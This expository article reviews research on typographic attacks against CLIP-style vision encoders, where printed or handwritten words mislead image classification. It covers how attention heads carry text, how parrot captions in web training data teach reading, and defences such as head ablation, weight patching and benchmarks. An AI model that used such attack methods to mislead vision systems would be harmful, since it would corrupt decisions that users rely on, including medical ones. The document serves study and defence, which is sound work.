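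The researchers then asked which image neurons contribute most to a match with sentences about feelings. The top neurons for "I feel confident" included one that detects overweight people, and those for "I feel pressured" included one that responds to Asian culture. These are spurious cues, since neither a person's weight nor their culture makes such a caption true. The analysis does not show how often these cues lead CLIP to a wrong answer.

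### Where the word appears in a vision transformer

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the written word in five OpenCLIP vision transformers. They took images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and printed the name of a wrong class at a random position on each. They then examined the class token, from which CLIP computes the image's embedding.

The researchers trained two *linear probes* on the class token at every layer, one to identify the object and the other to identify the printed word. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of a vector's entries for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. The encoder did not change, so a probe could succeed only if the class token already contained the information in an easily accessible form.

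The probe for the printed word had low accuracy in the early layers, improved abruptly in the second half of the network, and was right more than 99% of the time in the last layer of all five encoders. The object probe's accuracy grew gradually from layer to layer. CLIP's encoder thus seems to build up its representation of the object over many layers, while the word enters the class token late and within a few layers.

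The probe scored 99% at distinguishing 100 known words in three common fonts, which does not show that these encoders can read arbitrary words. Probes also show only what information a vector contains, and a model may not use all of it. To find out whether the word in the class token causes the wrong answers, the researchers had to intervene in the network.

They focused on the attention heads for two reasons. Attention is the only step in a transformer that moves information from the image patches to the class token, so any information about the written word must pass through it. The probes also became more accurate after most attention steps and less accurate after most of the small networks that follow them.

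### Finding the heads that favour text

For every head, Hufe and colleagues measured how much of the attention that the class token pays to the image goes to patches with text. Let $A_t(x)$ be the weight that a head gives to patch $t$ of image $x$ when it updates the class token. Let $m_t$ be 1 if the patch contains text and 0 if it does not. The head's *typographic attention score* is

$$T = \sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t} m_t\, A_t(x)}{\sum_{t} A_t(x)}$$

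The fraction is the share of patch attention that falls on text, and the outer sum adds this share over all test images. Dividing by the number of images would give an average between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of the heads.

The score leaves out the attention that the class token gives to itself. Suppose a head gives 40% of its weight to the class token, 45% to patches with text and 15% to the remaining patches. The text patches' share for this image is then 0.45/0.60, or 75%. The score can therefore be high even for a head that gives little attention to image patches overall.

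The researchers computed the scores on 10,000 photographs with text added at the bottom centre, so they knew which patches contained it. In the Base encoder, most heads showed no preference for text. A few, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the average. The word probe's accuracy began to rise steeply only after the layers with these heads.

The highest-scoring head in the Base encoder is in layer 6, counting from zero. It usually gave more weight to the patches when a picture had a word printed on it. The original ImageNet-100 pictures fell into two clusters, one with low patch attention and one with high. The researchers found watermarks and copyright notices in the high-attention cluster. The head thus responds to text already in the photographs as well as to the words the researchers added.

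A head may score highly without transmitting words. It multiplies its attention weights by vectors computed from the patches, so it may give a patch a large weight and still pass on something other than the text. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to Dyslexify in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. The objection applies to the ranking of the heads, but Hufe and colleagues used the ranking only to decide which heads to test first.

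### Switching the heads off

Dyslexify switches off one more head at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. It sets each head's contribution to the class token to zero and leaves the patch vectors unchanged. After each change, it measures accuracy on ImageNet-100 images with and without printed words.

- If the accuracy on pictures with words does not improve, the head stays on and the procedure moves to the next one.
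- If it improves, and the total loss on pictures without words is below one percentage point, the head stays off.
- The search ends when the loss reaches one point, or when too many heads in a row (the limit was ten) bring no improvement.

Because the procedure considers heads one by one, it can miss a group of heads that matter only in combination.

The table gives the results for the five encoders. In the reading test, the encoder has to match pictures of words to a short list of candidates. "On" is the accuracy of the original encoder, and "off" is the accuracy without the selected heads.

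| Encoder | Heads switched off | Word printed on picture: on / off (%) | No added word: on / off (%) | Reading test: on / off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 8 | 46.9 / 66.8 | 74.4 / 75.0 | 55.5 / 25.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 29 | 51.9 / 72.2 | 79.8 / 79.5 | 65.8 / 35.5 |
| ViT-H/14 | 24 | 54.1 / 75.3 | 83.7 / 83.4 | 63.5 / 51.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | 29 | 46.7 / 68.8 | 83.2 / 82.6 | 65.1 / 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 26 | 61.9 / 78.6 | 85.1 / 84.7 | 74.8 / 54.5 |

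Switching off a small number of attention heads raised accuracy on the attacked pictures by 17 to 22 points. Hufe and colleagues report that these were 4.5% to 10.1% of all heads. The highest figure, for ViT-L/14, is based on 12 heads per layer, but that encoder has 16, so the 29 heads switched off are about 7.6% of the total.

Accuracy on pictures without added words fell by less than one point, but the procedure nearly guaranteed this by stopping when the loss on the training images reached one point. On photographs of food and aircraft, which are a fairer test, accuracy fell by at most 1.7 points. The heads also mattered for real notes, although the researchers had selected them using computer-printed words. On three older collections of typographic attacks, accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points.

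The reading test supports the same explanation. All five encoders read text less accurately without these heads, as expected if the heads carry information about written words. ViT-B/16 lost more than half of its accuracy. The heads therefore also have a legitimate use, and an encoder without them is a poor choice for tasks that involve reading.

Turning off the selected heads does not remove all of the text's influence. ViT-bigG/14 could still read more than half of the test words with its selected heads off. Hufe and colleagues also tested object recognition with the heads on and the printed words blurred using a text detector. Blurring makes a word unreadable but does not uncover the part of the picture behind it. ViT-g/14 scored 79.6% on the blurred pictures, compared with 68.8% on the unblurred pictures with its selected heads off. The difference of almost 11 points suggests that a good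 part of the word's influence reached the class token by other routes. The difference was less than two points in ViT-B/16, so the selected heads seem to account for nearly all of the word's influence in that model.

The effect also appeared in a medical model. Hufe and colleagues tested WhyLesionCLIP, a version of ViT-L/14 for diagnosing skin lesions. Printed text lowered its accuracy on one set of melanoma pictures from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off selected heads raised it to 81.4%. On HAM10k, a collection with seven diagnoses, accuracy was only 35.7% even without the text. It fell to 19.5% with text, and switching off the heads raised it only to 24.4%.

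Switching off heads at random can also improve accuracy, so Liu and colleagues tested whether it matters which heads are switched off. They chose heads in the late layers by a different method and compared them with 20 random sets of the same size from the same layers. Switching off the selected heads raised accuracy on attacked pictures by 13 to 23 points, depending on the encoder. Switching off the random sets changed it by −5 to +8 points on average and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures far more. However, a few random sets did nearly as well as the selected heads. In ViT-bigG/14, the best random set raised accuracy by 12.6 points, compared with 12.8 for the selected heads.

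### Shifting attention away from the image

Hufe and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the selected heads stayed on. They fixed the weight that the class token gives to itself at a value $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and scaled the weights of the patches to fill the rest:

$$A^{\alpha} = \left[\ \alpha,\ \ (1-\alpha)\,\frac{A_1}{\sum_t A_t},\ \ (1-\alpha)\,\frac{A_2}{\sum_t A_t},\ \ldots\ \right]$$

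The first entry is the weight on the class token, and the others are the weights on the patches. The head in the earlier example puts 0.40 on the class token, 0.45 on the text patches and 0.15 on the other patches. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the weight on the text patches to 0.30 and the weight on the other patches to 0.10. At $\alpha = 1$ both are zero, and the head adds nothing from the image to the class token.

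A higher $\alpha$ should therefore weaken the attack, and the text of the paper reports that the probability of the printed word fell as $\alpha$ rose. The figure caption contradicts the equation by stating that a higher $\alpha$ increases attention to the patches. Liu and colleagues confirmed that a higher $\alpha$ weakens the attack. When they applied the same change to the heads they had selected in five encoders, accuracy on attacked pictures rose steadily from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$.

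Setting a head's output to zero removes everything it contributes, including what it draws from the class token itself, so the earlier results left open which information mattered. Changing $\alpha$ keeps the head active and varies only how much it draws from the image patches. The attack weakens gradually as that amount falls, so the information from the patches must mislead the model.

### Are neurons and heads parts of one mechanism?

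Goh and colleagues found the neurons in ResNets, and Hufe and colleagues found the attention heads in transformers, so the two results describe different networks. But both designs contain neurons and heads, and later work shows how the neurons and heads connect.

In a ResNet version of CLIP, the last neurons feed directly into the heads of the final attention layer. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, wrote the image embedding, before scaling to length 1, as a sum over every combination of neuron $n$, head $h$ and position $i$:

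$$\sum_{n}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} a_{i}^{h}\; z_{i,n}\; w^{n,h}$$

Here $z_{i,n}$ is the neuron's output at that position, $a_i^h$ is the head's weight on the position, and $w^{n,h}$ is a fixed vector for the neuron-head pair. If a neuron responds to the word on a note, the heads determine how much weight the note's position gets and in which direction the response moves the embedding.

The same neuron can have different effects through different heads. One neuron responded to butterflies in general, but its contribution through one particular head was largest for butterfly patterns on clothing. Bu and Gandelsman also found that accuracy on ImageNet fell by only about 5% when they kept the top 20% of neuron-head pairs and replaced the others with their average contributions.

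Neurons and heads also work in sequence in transformers, where the neurons are in the small networks between attention steps. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, found that these neurons affect the embedding mainly through attention heads in later layers, with almost no direct effect, and that each neuron matters for fewer than 2% of images. Many neurons encode the same concept, so switching off one reveals little because others compensate. If ResNets have the same redundancy, it could also complicate the missing test of the finance neuron.

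Neurons and heads are therefore plausibly stages of one process, in which neurons detect something in a patch and heads pass it on to the class token. But these two analyses concern neurons in general, and they do not trace a written word from the neurons that respond to it, through the heads that Dyslexify switches off, to a wrong answer.

A multimodal neuron responds to both a thing and its name, so switching it off to defend against typographic attacks should weaken recognition of both. The heads identified in Dyslexify, however, can be switched off with almost no loss in object recognition. Liu and colleagues found the same separation between reading and object recognition when they used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to break each head's output into components. In the heads they classed as text heads, the images that most activated a component were product labels, book covers,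 watermarks and engraved plaques, which shared little except that they contained writing. In other heads, a component's top images showed one kind of object.

CLIP handles written words and objects partly in separate attention heads, at least in its late transformer layers. The class token combines their outputs, so the written word "taxi" and a visible taxi can both raise the image's similarity to the label "taxi". This agrees with the finding that longer labels can restore the right answer.

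### How do letters become a concept?

Knowing which heads transmit a word does not explain how the encoder derives the word's meaning from a pattern of strokes. When "meow" leads CLIP to answer "Siamese cat", the encoder must distinguish the word from others and connect it with cats.

Some components deal with spelling more than meaning. Goh and colleagues found a neuron for the ending "-ing", whose output depends roughly on how many letters would have to change to turn the visible text into "-ing". They suspect that such neurons help represent words that the encoder cannot fully read. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt studied a transformer in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023). They searched for the descriptions that best captured how each attention head's output varied between images. For one head near the end of ViT-L/14, the top five descriptions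 all had the form "A photo with the letter V", each with a different letter. Dreyer and colleagues also found components linked to typography in the output of the last layer.

Liu and colleagues tested whether text heads need readable words. They scored the heads once with real words and once with scrambled characters in the same place. The two rankings were almost identical in ViT-B/16 (rank correlation 0.98) and similar in ViT-H/14 (0.79). So the heads that respond most to words are largely the ones that respond most to anything that looks like writing. In ViT-B/16, even a plain border produced a fairly similar ranking, so some of its text heads may respond only to the edges of the picture.

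A head that responds to writing in general can still have components that are specific to single words, so the signal it passes on can differ from text to text. In another test, Liu and colleagues placed 100 different words on pictures and examined the components that responded to text. In one late layer of ViT-B/16, 69% of these components had the same word on at least half of their ten top images. Different heads also seem to pick up different words. In ViT-B/16, one head picked up "cauliflower" in one picture but missed "pot" in another, and a different head did better on "pot".

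It is still unclear where the connection to meaning arises. It could already exist in the patch vectors before the text heads read them, or later layers could create it after the word has reached the class token. The high-scoring head in layer 6 of the Base encoder is consistent with the second possibility. Gandelsman and colleagues found that the last four attention layers make most of the direct contribution to the embedding, and layer 6 comes before them, so later layers may further process much of what this head adds before it reaches the embedding.

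The answer probably differs between encoders and may differ again in chat models. Dyslexify changes only the class token, while models such as LLaVA use the patch vectors, which may still contain the word. Liu and colleagues therefore switched off text heads for all patches in the encoders of three families of chat models. This modestly helped Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL answer questions about pictures with misleading text, but it did not help InternVL3.5. In Gemma 3, switching off a random set of heads worked just as well on the two easier sets of attacked pictures. The neat localisation found in CLIP therefore does not carry over to these encoders.

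The languages CLIP can read give one clue to where the meanings come from. OpenAI had filtered the training data for English, yet one neuron for positive feelings also responds to a printed "thank you" in French, German and Spanish. Goh and colleagues found that CLIP linked writing in other scripts, such as Arabic or Chinese, to a region of the world, but they found no case in which it linked a word in those scripts to its meaning.

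## Why did training teach CLIP to read?

CLIP learned to read because many captions on the web repeat words visible in the picture. In LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image-text pairs, a third of the images contain at least one word from their caption. Training without such images makes typographic attacks much less effective, but also makes models worse at tasks that involve text.

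### How reading lowers the loss

The contrastive loss is low when the model picks out an image's own caption from a batch of 32,768. For example, a batch might contain 100 captions for books, one of which is "The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo - Stieg Larsson". For that book's cover, a model that guesses blindly gives the right caption a probability of 1/32,768, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that, 10.4. A model that recognises a book but cannot read can narrow the choice to the 100 book captions, which lowers the loss to 4.6. If the model reads the title and gives the right caption a probability of 90%, the loss drops to 0.1.

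CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, and reading the text in a picture is often the correct way to do this. Reading titles would not help a supervised classifier that has a single label for all book covers.

### Parrot captions

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) measured how often captions repeat words visible in their images. They ran a text-recognition program on the images in LAION-2B and compared the words it found in each image with the caption. A *parrot caption* is one that shares at least one word with the text in its image.

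The program found text in 54.6% of the images, and 61% of these had a parrot caption. About 15% of all caption words also appeared in the image. Counting near matches, to allow for words the program misspelled, raised the share to 30%. The count includes ordinary words such as "the", so some parrot captions have little to do with the text in the image.

These figures don't show whether anything besides the text in the image matches the caption. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, sorted 500 random LAION image-caption pairs by hand. In 19% of them, both the text in the image and the rest of the image matched the caption. In another 21%, only the text did, so a model could match those images to their captions only by reading.

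Lin and colleagues also tested how much OpenAI's ViT-B/32 relies on the repeated words, using the *CLIP score*, the cosine between an image's embedding and its caption's. Images with text averaged 0.336. Painting over the repeated words lowered the average to 0.299, while painting over areas of similar size elsewhere lowered it only to 0.334. At CLIP's usual scale of 100, that difference of 0.035 changes the odds of a match by a factor of more than 30. The drop is probably smaller for web images in general, because LAION had kept only pairs that scored well with the text in place.

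### Does repeated text cause the reading?

Lin and colleagues tested the effect of the captions directly by training small CLIP models with the same settings on different selections from LAION-2B. The table shows the models' zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet after training on 3 million pairs.

| Training pairs | ResNet-50 (%) | ViT-B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 20.4 | 13.1 |
| No text in the image | 22.8 | 16.2 |
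| Text in every image | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Text in every image, none of it in the caption | 19.3 | 13.2 |
| At least 30% of caption words visible | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| All caption words visible | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Text in the images did almost no harm when the captions did not repeat it. Models trained on parrot captions, which do repeat it, learned little about objects but did learn to read. Models trained only on images with text matched pictures of single words to those words better than models trained on random pairs or on images without text. Raising the share of repeated words in the captions did not improve reading further, perhaps because captions with a higher share were shorter.

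The selections also differ in subject, since images with parrot captions include many posters, book covers and advertisements. Maini and colleagues avoided this problem by adding text to photographs. They started with 180,000 captioned ImageNet photographs and measured how accuracy changed as they added more image-caption pairs. An extra photograph was about equally useful with no text, with random text or with its own caption printed on it. An unrelated picture with the caption printed on it did as much harm as a mislabelled picture. Text therefore hurts object recognition mainly when it is the only link between image and caption. The experiment measured accuracy only on ordinary photographs, so it does not show whether the kinds of pairs that seemed harmless make a model easier to attack.

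### Reading comes late

CLIP learns to read later than it learns to recognise objects, even though shortcuts are often easy to learn. *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models* (Park, Chun and colleagues, 2025) tested ViT-B/16 models throughout training on whether they could match a picture containing a written sentence to the same sentence as text. Accuracy on ImageNet rose steadily from the start, but the ability to read appeared abruptly after about 200 million training examples. Among 114 public models, this ability appeared at an ImageNet accuracy of around 40%.

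This fits the SCAM results, in which encoders trained on at most 128 million examples were barely affected by handwritten notes. The threshold probably depends on the data, because Lin and colleagues' models learned to read from only 3 million distinct pairs when those pairs were rich in text.

Early reading may be little more than word matching. In Park and colleagues' test, the models found the right sentence for more than 70% of the pictures of text. When they had to match a picture of text to a photograph of the scene it described, the ViT-B/16 models succeeded only about 10% of the time, and a larger model about 20%. The researchers suggest that the ability to match text to photographs in this way develops slowly because the loss compares images with captions and never directly with other images.

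### Filtering with an earlier CLIP

Much of the web's image-text data is poor, so dataset builders often use an existing CLIP model to select pairs. LAION scored pairs with OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 and discarded those below about 0.28. Pairs score higher when the image shows words from the caption, so the filter favours these "parrot captions". A new model trained on the filtered data then sees more examples in which reading helps match images to captions. If that model filters the next dataset, the effect can build up.

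A model may learn little about objects from image-caption pairs with high CLIP scores. Lin and colleagues selected sets of pairs by how much the score fell when they removed the text from the images, then trained a ResNet-50 on each set. From the least to the most text-dependent set, the average CLIP score rose from 0.319 to 0.376, while the ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy fell from 18.1% to 0.9%.

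This feedback loop cannot have taught the first CLIP to read, because no CLIP model existed yet to filter its training data. OpenAI selected the original image-caption pairs with a list of common words and names, according to *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025). Parrot captions also occur in Conceptual 12M, whose builders filtered it with rules instead of CLIP. In that dataset, 6% of caption words appear as text in the image, compared with 15% in LAION-2B.

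SCAM provides a partial test of the loop, since handwritten notes misled the ViT-B/16 trained on CLIP-filtered pairs more often than the one trained on the unfiltered pool. But the two encoders also differ in dataset size and accuracy, as Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) show in *DataComp*, the project that created the pool. The filtered set has 384 million pairs and the pool 1.28 billion, although both encoders processed 1.28 billion examples in training. The encoder trained on the pool is worse at recognising objects, and its ImageNet accuracy of 45.9% is only slightly above the level at which reading tends to appear. The notes may therefore mislead it less often because it reads poorly.

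Gadre and colleagues also applied other filters to the same pool, which allows a fairer comparison. The last column is the accuracy Westerhoff and colleagues measured on the handwritten notes.

| Selection of training pairs | Pairs (millions) | ImageNet (%) | Handwritten notes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 1,280 | 45.9 | 88.7 |
| English captions, minimum caption length and image size | 298 | 51.6 | 90.1 |
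| Captions with ImageNet class names | 317 | 56.1 | 91.8 |
| Images similar to ImageNet | 293 | 57.2 | 91.0 |
| LAION's filter | 130 | 55.3 | 79.2 |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 384 | 57.8 | 71.2 |
| Top 30% by CLIP score and similar to ImageNet | 140 | 63.1 | 80.1 |

The three selections that use CLIP scores have the three lowest results on the notes. The top 30% by CLIP score and the images similar to ImageNet are sets of broadly similar size and produced almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but their results on the notes differ by 20 points, so dataset size and object recognition cannot explain the whole gap. Differences in reading skill could, but nobody measured how well these seven encoders read. Better reading by the CLIP-filtered encoders would fit the feedback loop, but selecting images similar to ImageNet may also have removed many book covers and posters.

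Among larger encoders, ViT-L/14 models trained on 12.8 billion examples, the one trained on the unfiltered pool scored 74.7% on the notes. The one trained on data selected with LAION's filter scored about the same, at 74.9%, but the one trained on the top 30% of pairs by CLIP score reached only 57.6%. With enough training, then, unfiltered web data also produces a susceptible encoder, and not every CLIP filter makes the encoder more susceptible. The choice of filtering model may explain the difference between the filters, since the top-30% filter used OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which handwriting misleads more often than the ViT-B/32 used in LAION's filter. However, the two filters also keep different numbers of pairs.

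### Training without text

The most direct remedy is to leave out images with text. Cao, Zhang and colleagues at Apple tested this in *Less is More* (2023). A text detector found writing in about 40% of their 1.1 billion training images. They trained one ViT-B/16 on all the image-caption pairs, one on the 0.7 billion pairs without detected text, and one on all pairs with the text blurred. To control for the smaller dataset, they trained a fourth model on a random 0.7 billion pairs.

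For the attack test, they printed the name of an easily confused class on each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures.

| Training data | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet with a wrong word (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 68.7 | 35.7 |
| Random 0.7 billion | 68.2 | 35.7 |
| Text blurred | 68.3 | 45.8 |
| No images with text | 70.8 | 68.8 |

Removing the images from the training set almost eliminated the effect of the printed word and slightly improved ordinary accuracy. With a ViT-L/14, accuracy on the attacked pictures rose from 41.5% to 74.6%, while ordinary accuracy barely changed. Blurring the text helped much less, possibly because an image with several pieces of text stays in the training set even if the detector misses some of them. The missed text is left unblurred, so reading it can still help the model during training.

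Removing every image with text also discards useful pictures, such as a wine bottle with a label. The T-MARS method is designed to keep them. It covers the text with the average colour of the surrounding pixels, computes the CLIP score of the covered image and its original caption, and drops the half of the pairs with the lowest scores. The model then trains on the remaining pairs, using the original images. In the hand-sorted sample, T-MARS kept 7% of the pairs in which only the text matched the caption, and 48% of those in which the rest of the picture matched too. A filter that removed any image whose text matched the caption kept 8% of the first group and 22% of the second.

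On a pool of 64 million LAION pairs, filtering with T-MARS raised the ImageNet accuracy of a ViT-B/32 from 20.4% to 25.8%. Keeping the half of the pairs with the highest ordinary CLIP scores gave 20.1%. T-MARS covers the text in images before scoring them, so the text doesn't directly influence the selection, but many of the remaining images still contain words from their captions. Maini and colleagues tested object recognition and image-text matching, not typographic attacks, so their results do not show how much the method protects against such attacks.

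### What models lose without text

Cao and colleagues acknowledged that their model might lose the ability to read and recommended a separate program for reading text. Lin and colleagues measured this loss in BLIP, a vision-language model that can also answer questions and write captions. They trained it on 3 million pairs, then further on each task. In the table, the search columns give the percentage of captions for which the model ranked the right image first.

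| First training set | Questions about photos (%) | Questions about text in photos (%) | Image search, COCO photos (%) | Image search, photos with text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 71.1 | 15.4 | 48.9 | 56.3 |
| No images with text | 71.2 | 13.7 | 50.0 | 31.8 |
| Only images with text | 68.9 | 19.1 | 42.9 | 70.1 |

When first trained on images that contained no text, BLIP did slightly better on ordinary photographs but scored more than 24 points lower when searching for images with text. Further training on each task did not make up for this loss. Training only on images with text had the opposite effect, although the most text-dependent selections of images eventually made BLIP worse at reading tasks as well.

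### Machine-written captions

Developers can replace captions instead of removing images. Web captions often leave out much of what an image shows, and a captioning model can describe the image in more detail. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes such captions as standard for training image generators and releases a set for about 490 million images.

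Writing new captions does not necessarily break the link between the words in an image and its caption, because a captioning model that can read may copy those words. Oh and colleagues count visible text among the eight kinds of detail they look for in a caption. Developers of image generators have a reason to keep some images that contain text, since they want their models to produce legible writing. The filter in *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) keeps images with almost no text and the few with large, clear text. It removes about 3.3 million of 39.1 million images, mostly ones with scribbles or small print.

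Developers also use machine-written captions to train CLIP models. *LAION-BVD* (2026), which presents a large video dataset, reports generating captions for 300 million video frames for this purpose. It is unclear whether such captions make CLIP more resistant to typographic attacks. *SuperCLIP* (2025) reports that raising the share of long, machine-written captions tends to lower CLIP's performance, and an earlier team had to search for a good mixture of old and new captions.

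## Can the effect of written text be removed, and at what cost?

The best defences restore much of the accuracy that CLIP loses to misleading words, and they lower its accuracy on ordinary pictures by about half a percentage point. They do more harm to its ability to read, and a model that ignores writing fails when the user asks about the writing itself, as with a road sign or a medicine label. Newer methods for chat models are therefore meant to make the use of text depend on the question.

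### Early defences

In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) looked for a part of CLIP's embedding space that represents objects but not spelling. They had found that OpenAI's ViT-B/32 could match a picture of a nonsense string to the correct text among 20,000 candidates 62% of the time. Since these strings have no meaning, the encoder must process spelling partly separately from meaning.

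One method uses a trained matrix $W$ to turn CLIP's 512-number embeddings into 256-number vectors, then compares $Wv$ with $Wt$ instead of comparing the image embedding $v$ with the label embedding $t$. The training pictures were ImageNet images with random words printed on them. Training moved each picture's vector closer to those of the original picture and the true label, and away from that of the written word. An extra term kept $WW^{\top}$ close to the identity matrix, so that $W$ mostly selects directions that already exist in CLIP's space. Without this term, ImageNet accuracy fell to 13%.

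On 180 photographs of objects with real notes, the projection raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2%. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 33.0% to 40.6% on pictures with a printed word but lowered it from 56.7% to 50.4% on the same pictures without one. It therefore improves overall accuracy on ImageNet only if more than about 45% of the pictures carry a misleading word.

The projection removed almost all of the model's ability to read. The original model matched pictures of English words to the right text 76% of the time, and the projected one did so 1.4% of the time. Materzyńska and colleagues also trained a matrix to isolate the ability to read, keeping only 64 dimensions. It raised the reading score to 92% and lowered ImageNet accuracy to 0.2%. CLIP therefore represents spelling and objects in largely separable directions, although it normally uses both together.

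PAINT changes the encoder's own weights. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (2022), first retrained CLIP on pictures of scenes with wrong class names printed on them. Such retraining can damage other abilities, so they then averaged the old and new weights:

$$\theta_{\text{patched}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{retrained}}$$

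Here $\theta$ is the set of all the model's weights, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The researchers chose the $\alpha$ that gave the best average accuracy on held-out pictures from ImageNet and from the retraining task. ViT-L/14 gained 41 points on their 110 photographs of real notes and lost less than one point on ImageNet. Larger encoders were easier to mislead at first but also easier to repair. ImageNet does not test reading, so the small loss does not show how well the patched model reads.

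Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, changed the labels without changing the model's weights. They trained a single artificial word that goes before each class name and makes the label less likely to match a word written in the image. Unlike labels that mention the attack word, the prefix doesn't require the user to know that word. The image embedding stays the same, so anyone who needs the text can leave the prefix out.

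### Finding the text heads without labelled pictures

Dyslexify needs labelled pictures to identify which attention heads to switch off. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, use neither labels nor training to find the heads that carry information about written words. They score each head on both how strongly it attends to the text and what it copies from it.

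They print words on 1,280 ImageNet pictures, so they know which patches contain text. For each head in the last fifth of the layers, they draw random directions in the space of the head's output. Let $A_j$ be the attention that the class token pays to patch $j$, and $V_j$ how far the information from that patch points in the chosen direction. The head delivers the weighted sum $F = \sum_k A_k V_k$. The contribution of patch $j$ is

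$$A_j\,(V_j - F)$$

This is the rate at which $F$ would grow if the head's raw attention score for that patch increased.

Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.4 on a patch with text and 0.3 on each of two other patches, and the values of $V$ are 2, 1.5 and 0, respectively. Then $F$ is 1.25. The text patch contributes 0.4 × (2 − 1.25) = 0.30, and the second patch contributes 0.3 × (1.5 − 1.25) = 0.075. The method counts the third contribution as zero because it is negative. The two patches without text average 0.0375, so the text's share is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.0375), or 89%. If $V$ were 2 for all three patches, every contribution would be zero, however much attention the text received.

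A head's final score is its average share over all pictures and random directions. The method selects heads that score at least one standard deviation above the average for their layer and stops them from passing information from the patches to the class token. The search takes less than a minute per encoder on one GPU.

Liu and colleagues justify using random directions by showing that, with enough of them, at least one is likely to line up well with a concept such as spelling. But the score averages over all directions instead of using the best one, so this argument does not fully explain why the method works.

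The table gives average accuracy over five OpenCLIP encoders. For the column with generated text, an image-editing model added billboards, neon signs, watermarks and other text to 5,000 pictures from ImageNet-100.

| Defence | RTA-100 (%) | Materzyńska photos (%) | PAINT photos (%) | Generated text (%) | No added text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 51.3 | 54.8 | 57.7 | 81.5 |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 81.4 |
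| Dyslexify | 67.0 | 67.6 | 70.1 | 72.8 | 81.3 |
| Concept localization | 71.7 | 78.7 | 74.7 | 77.0 | 81.0 |

Concept localization has the best averages on all four attacked sets, and it would improve overall accuracy on ImageNet-100 even if only about 3% of the pictures carried a misleading word. But with ViT-L/14, Dyslexify scored higher on the PAINT photographs, at 72.8% against 68.9%. The comparison also put Dyslexify at a disadvantage by limiting it to the same small sample of pictures. With its full labelled set, Dyslexify averaged 68.5% to 72.2% on the three older collections, still below concept localization.

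The half-point loss in the last column is for object recognition only. Liu and colleagues did not report how well the altered encoders read text. These encoders probably read less well than the originals, as encoders do when Dyslexify disables some of their attention heads.

### When the text is the evidence

An image might show a white bottle labelled "ibuprofen" with a note beside it that reads "lamp". If the user asks what the object is, the model should answer "bottle" and ignore the note. If the user asks which medicine it is, the label is the only evidence, since many medicines come in white bottles. A model that cannot read may answer the first question correctly but can only guess at the second. To answer both, a model has to read the label and the note and identify which, if either, is relevant to the question.

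The projection, Dyslexify and concept localization all aim to reduce the influence of text regardless of the question. In most chat models the vision encoder processes the picture without access to the question, so a change to the encoder alone cannot adapt to the question. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that receives an instruction along with the picture and can represent either the object or the written word, though someone still has to choose the instruction. When instructed to ignore the text, it was more accurate on attacked ImageNet pictures than the baseline models, which scored 48.3%.

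*Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe et al., 2025) introduces RIO-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can both read and ignore text in the same scene. Its test set has 3,166 photographs that contain text, each with one question about an object and one about the text. Each question comes in versions with and without misleading text added to the picture. For object questions, the added text names a wrong object. For text questions, it gives a wrong answer, such as "Go" where the real sign reads "Stop", and is placed away from the real text.

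They also trained chat models on 16,000 examples, using two different training sets. One had only object questions with misleading words, which rewards a model for ignoring text. The other was half object questions and half text questions. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about objects and open questions about text.

| Model and training | Object, clean (%) | Object, attacked (%) | Text, clean (%) | Text, attacked (%) |
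|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, original | 92.5 | 68.3 | 54.5 | 49.7 |
| object questions only | 96.8 | 97.6 | 15.3 | 12.0 |
| object and text questions | 97.2 | 97.0 | 53.2 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, original | 96.9 | 65.9 | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| object questions only | 98.4 | 99.0 | 80.9 | 72.8 |
| object and text questions | 98.0 | 98.5 | 84.3 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, original | 95.5 | 59.2 | 65.5 | 56.2 |
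| object questions only | 98.1 | 98.8 | 58.5 | 44.4 |
| object and text questions | 97.6 | 98.6 | 81.3 | 81.7 |

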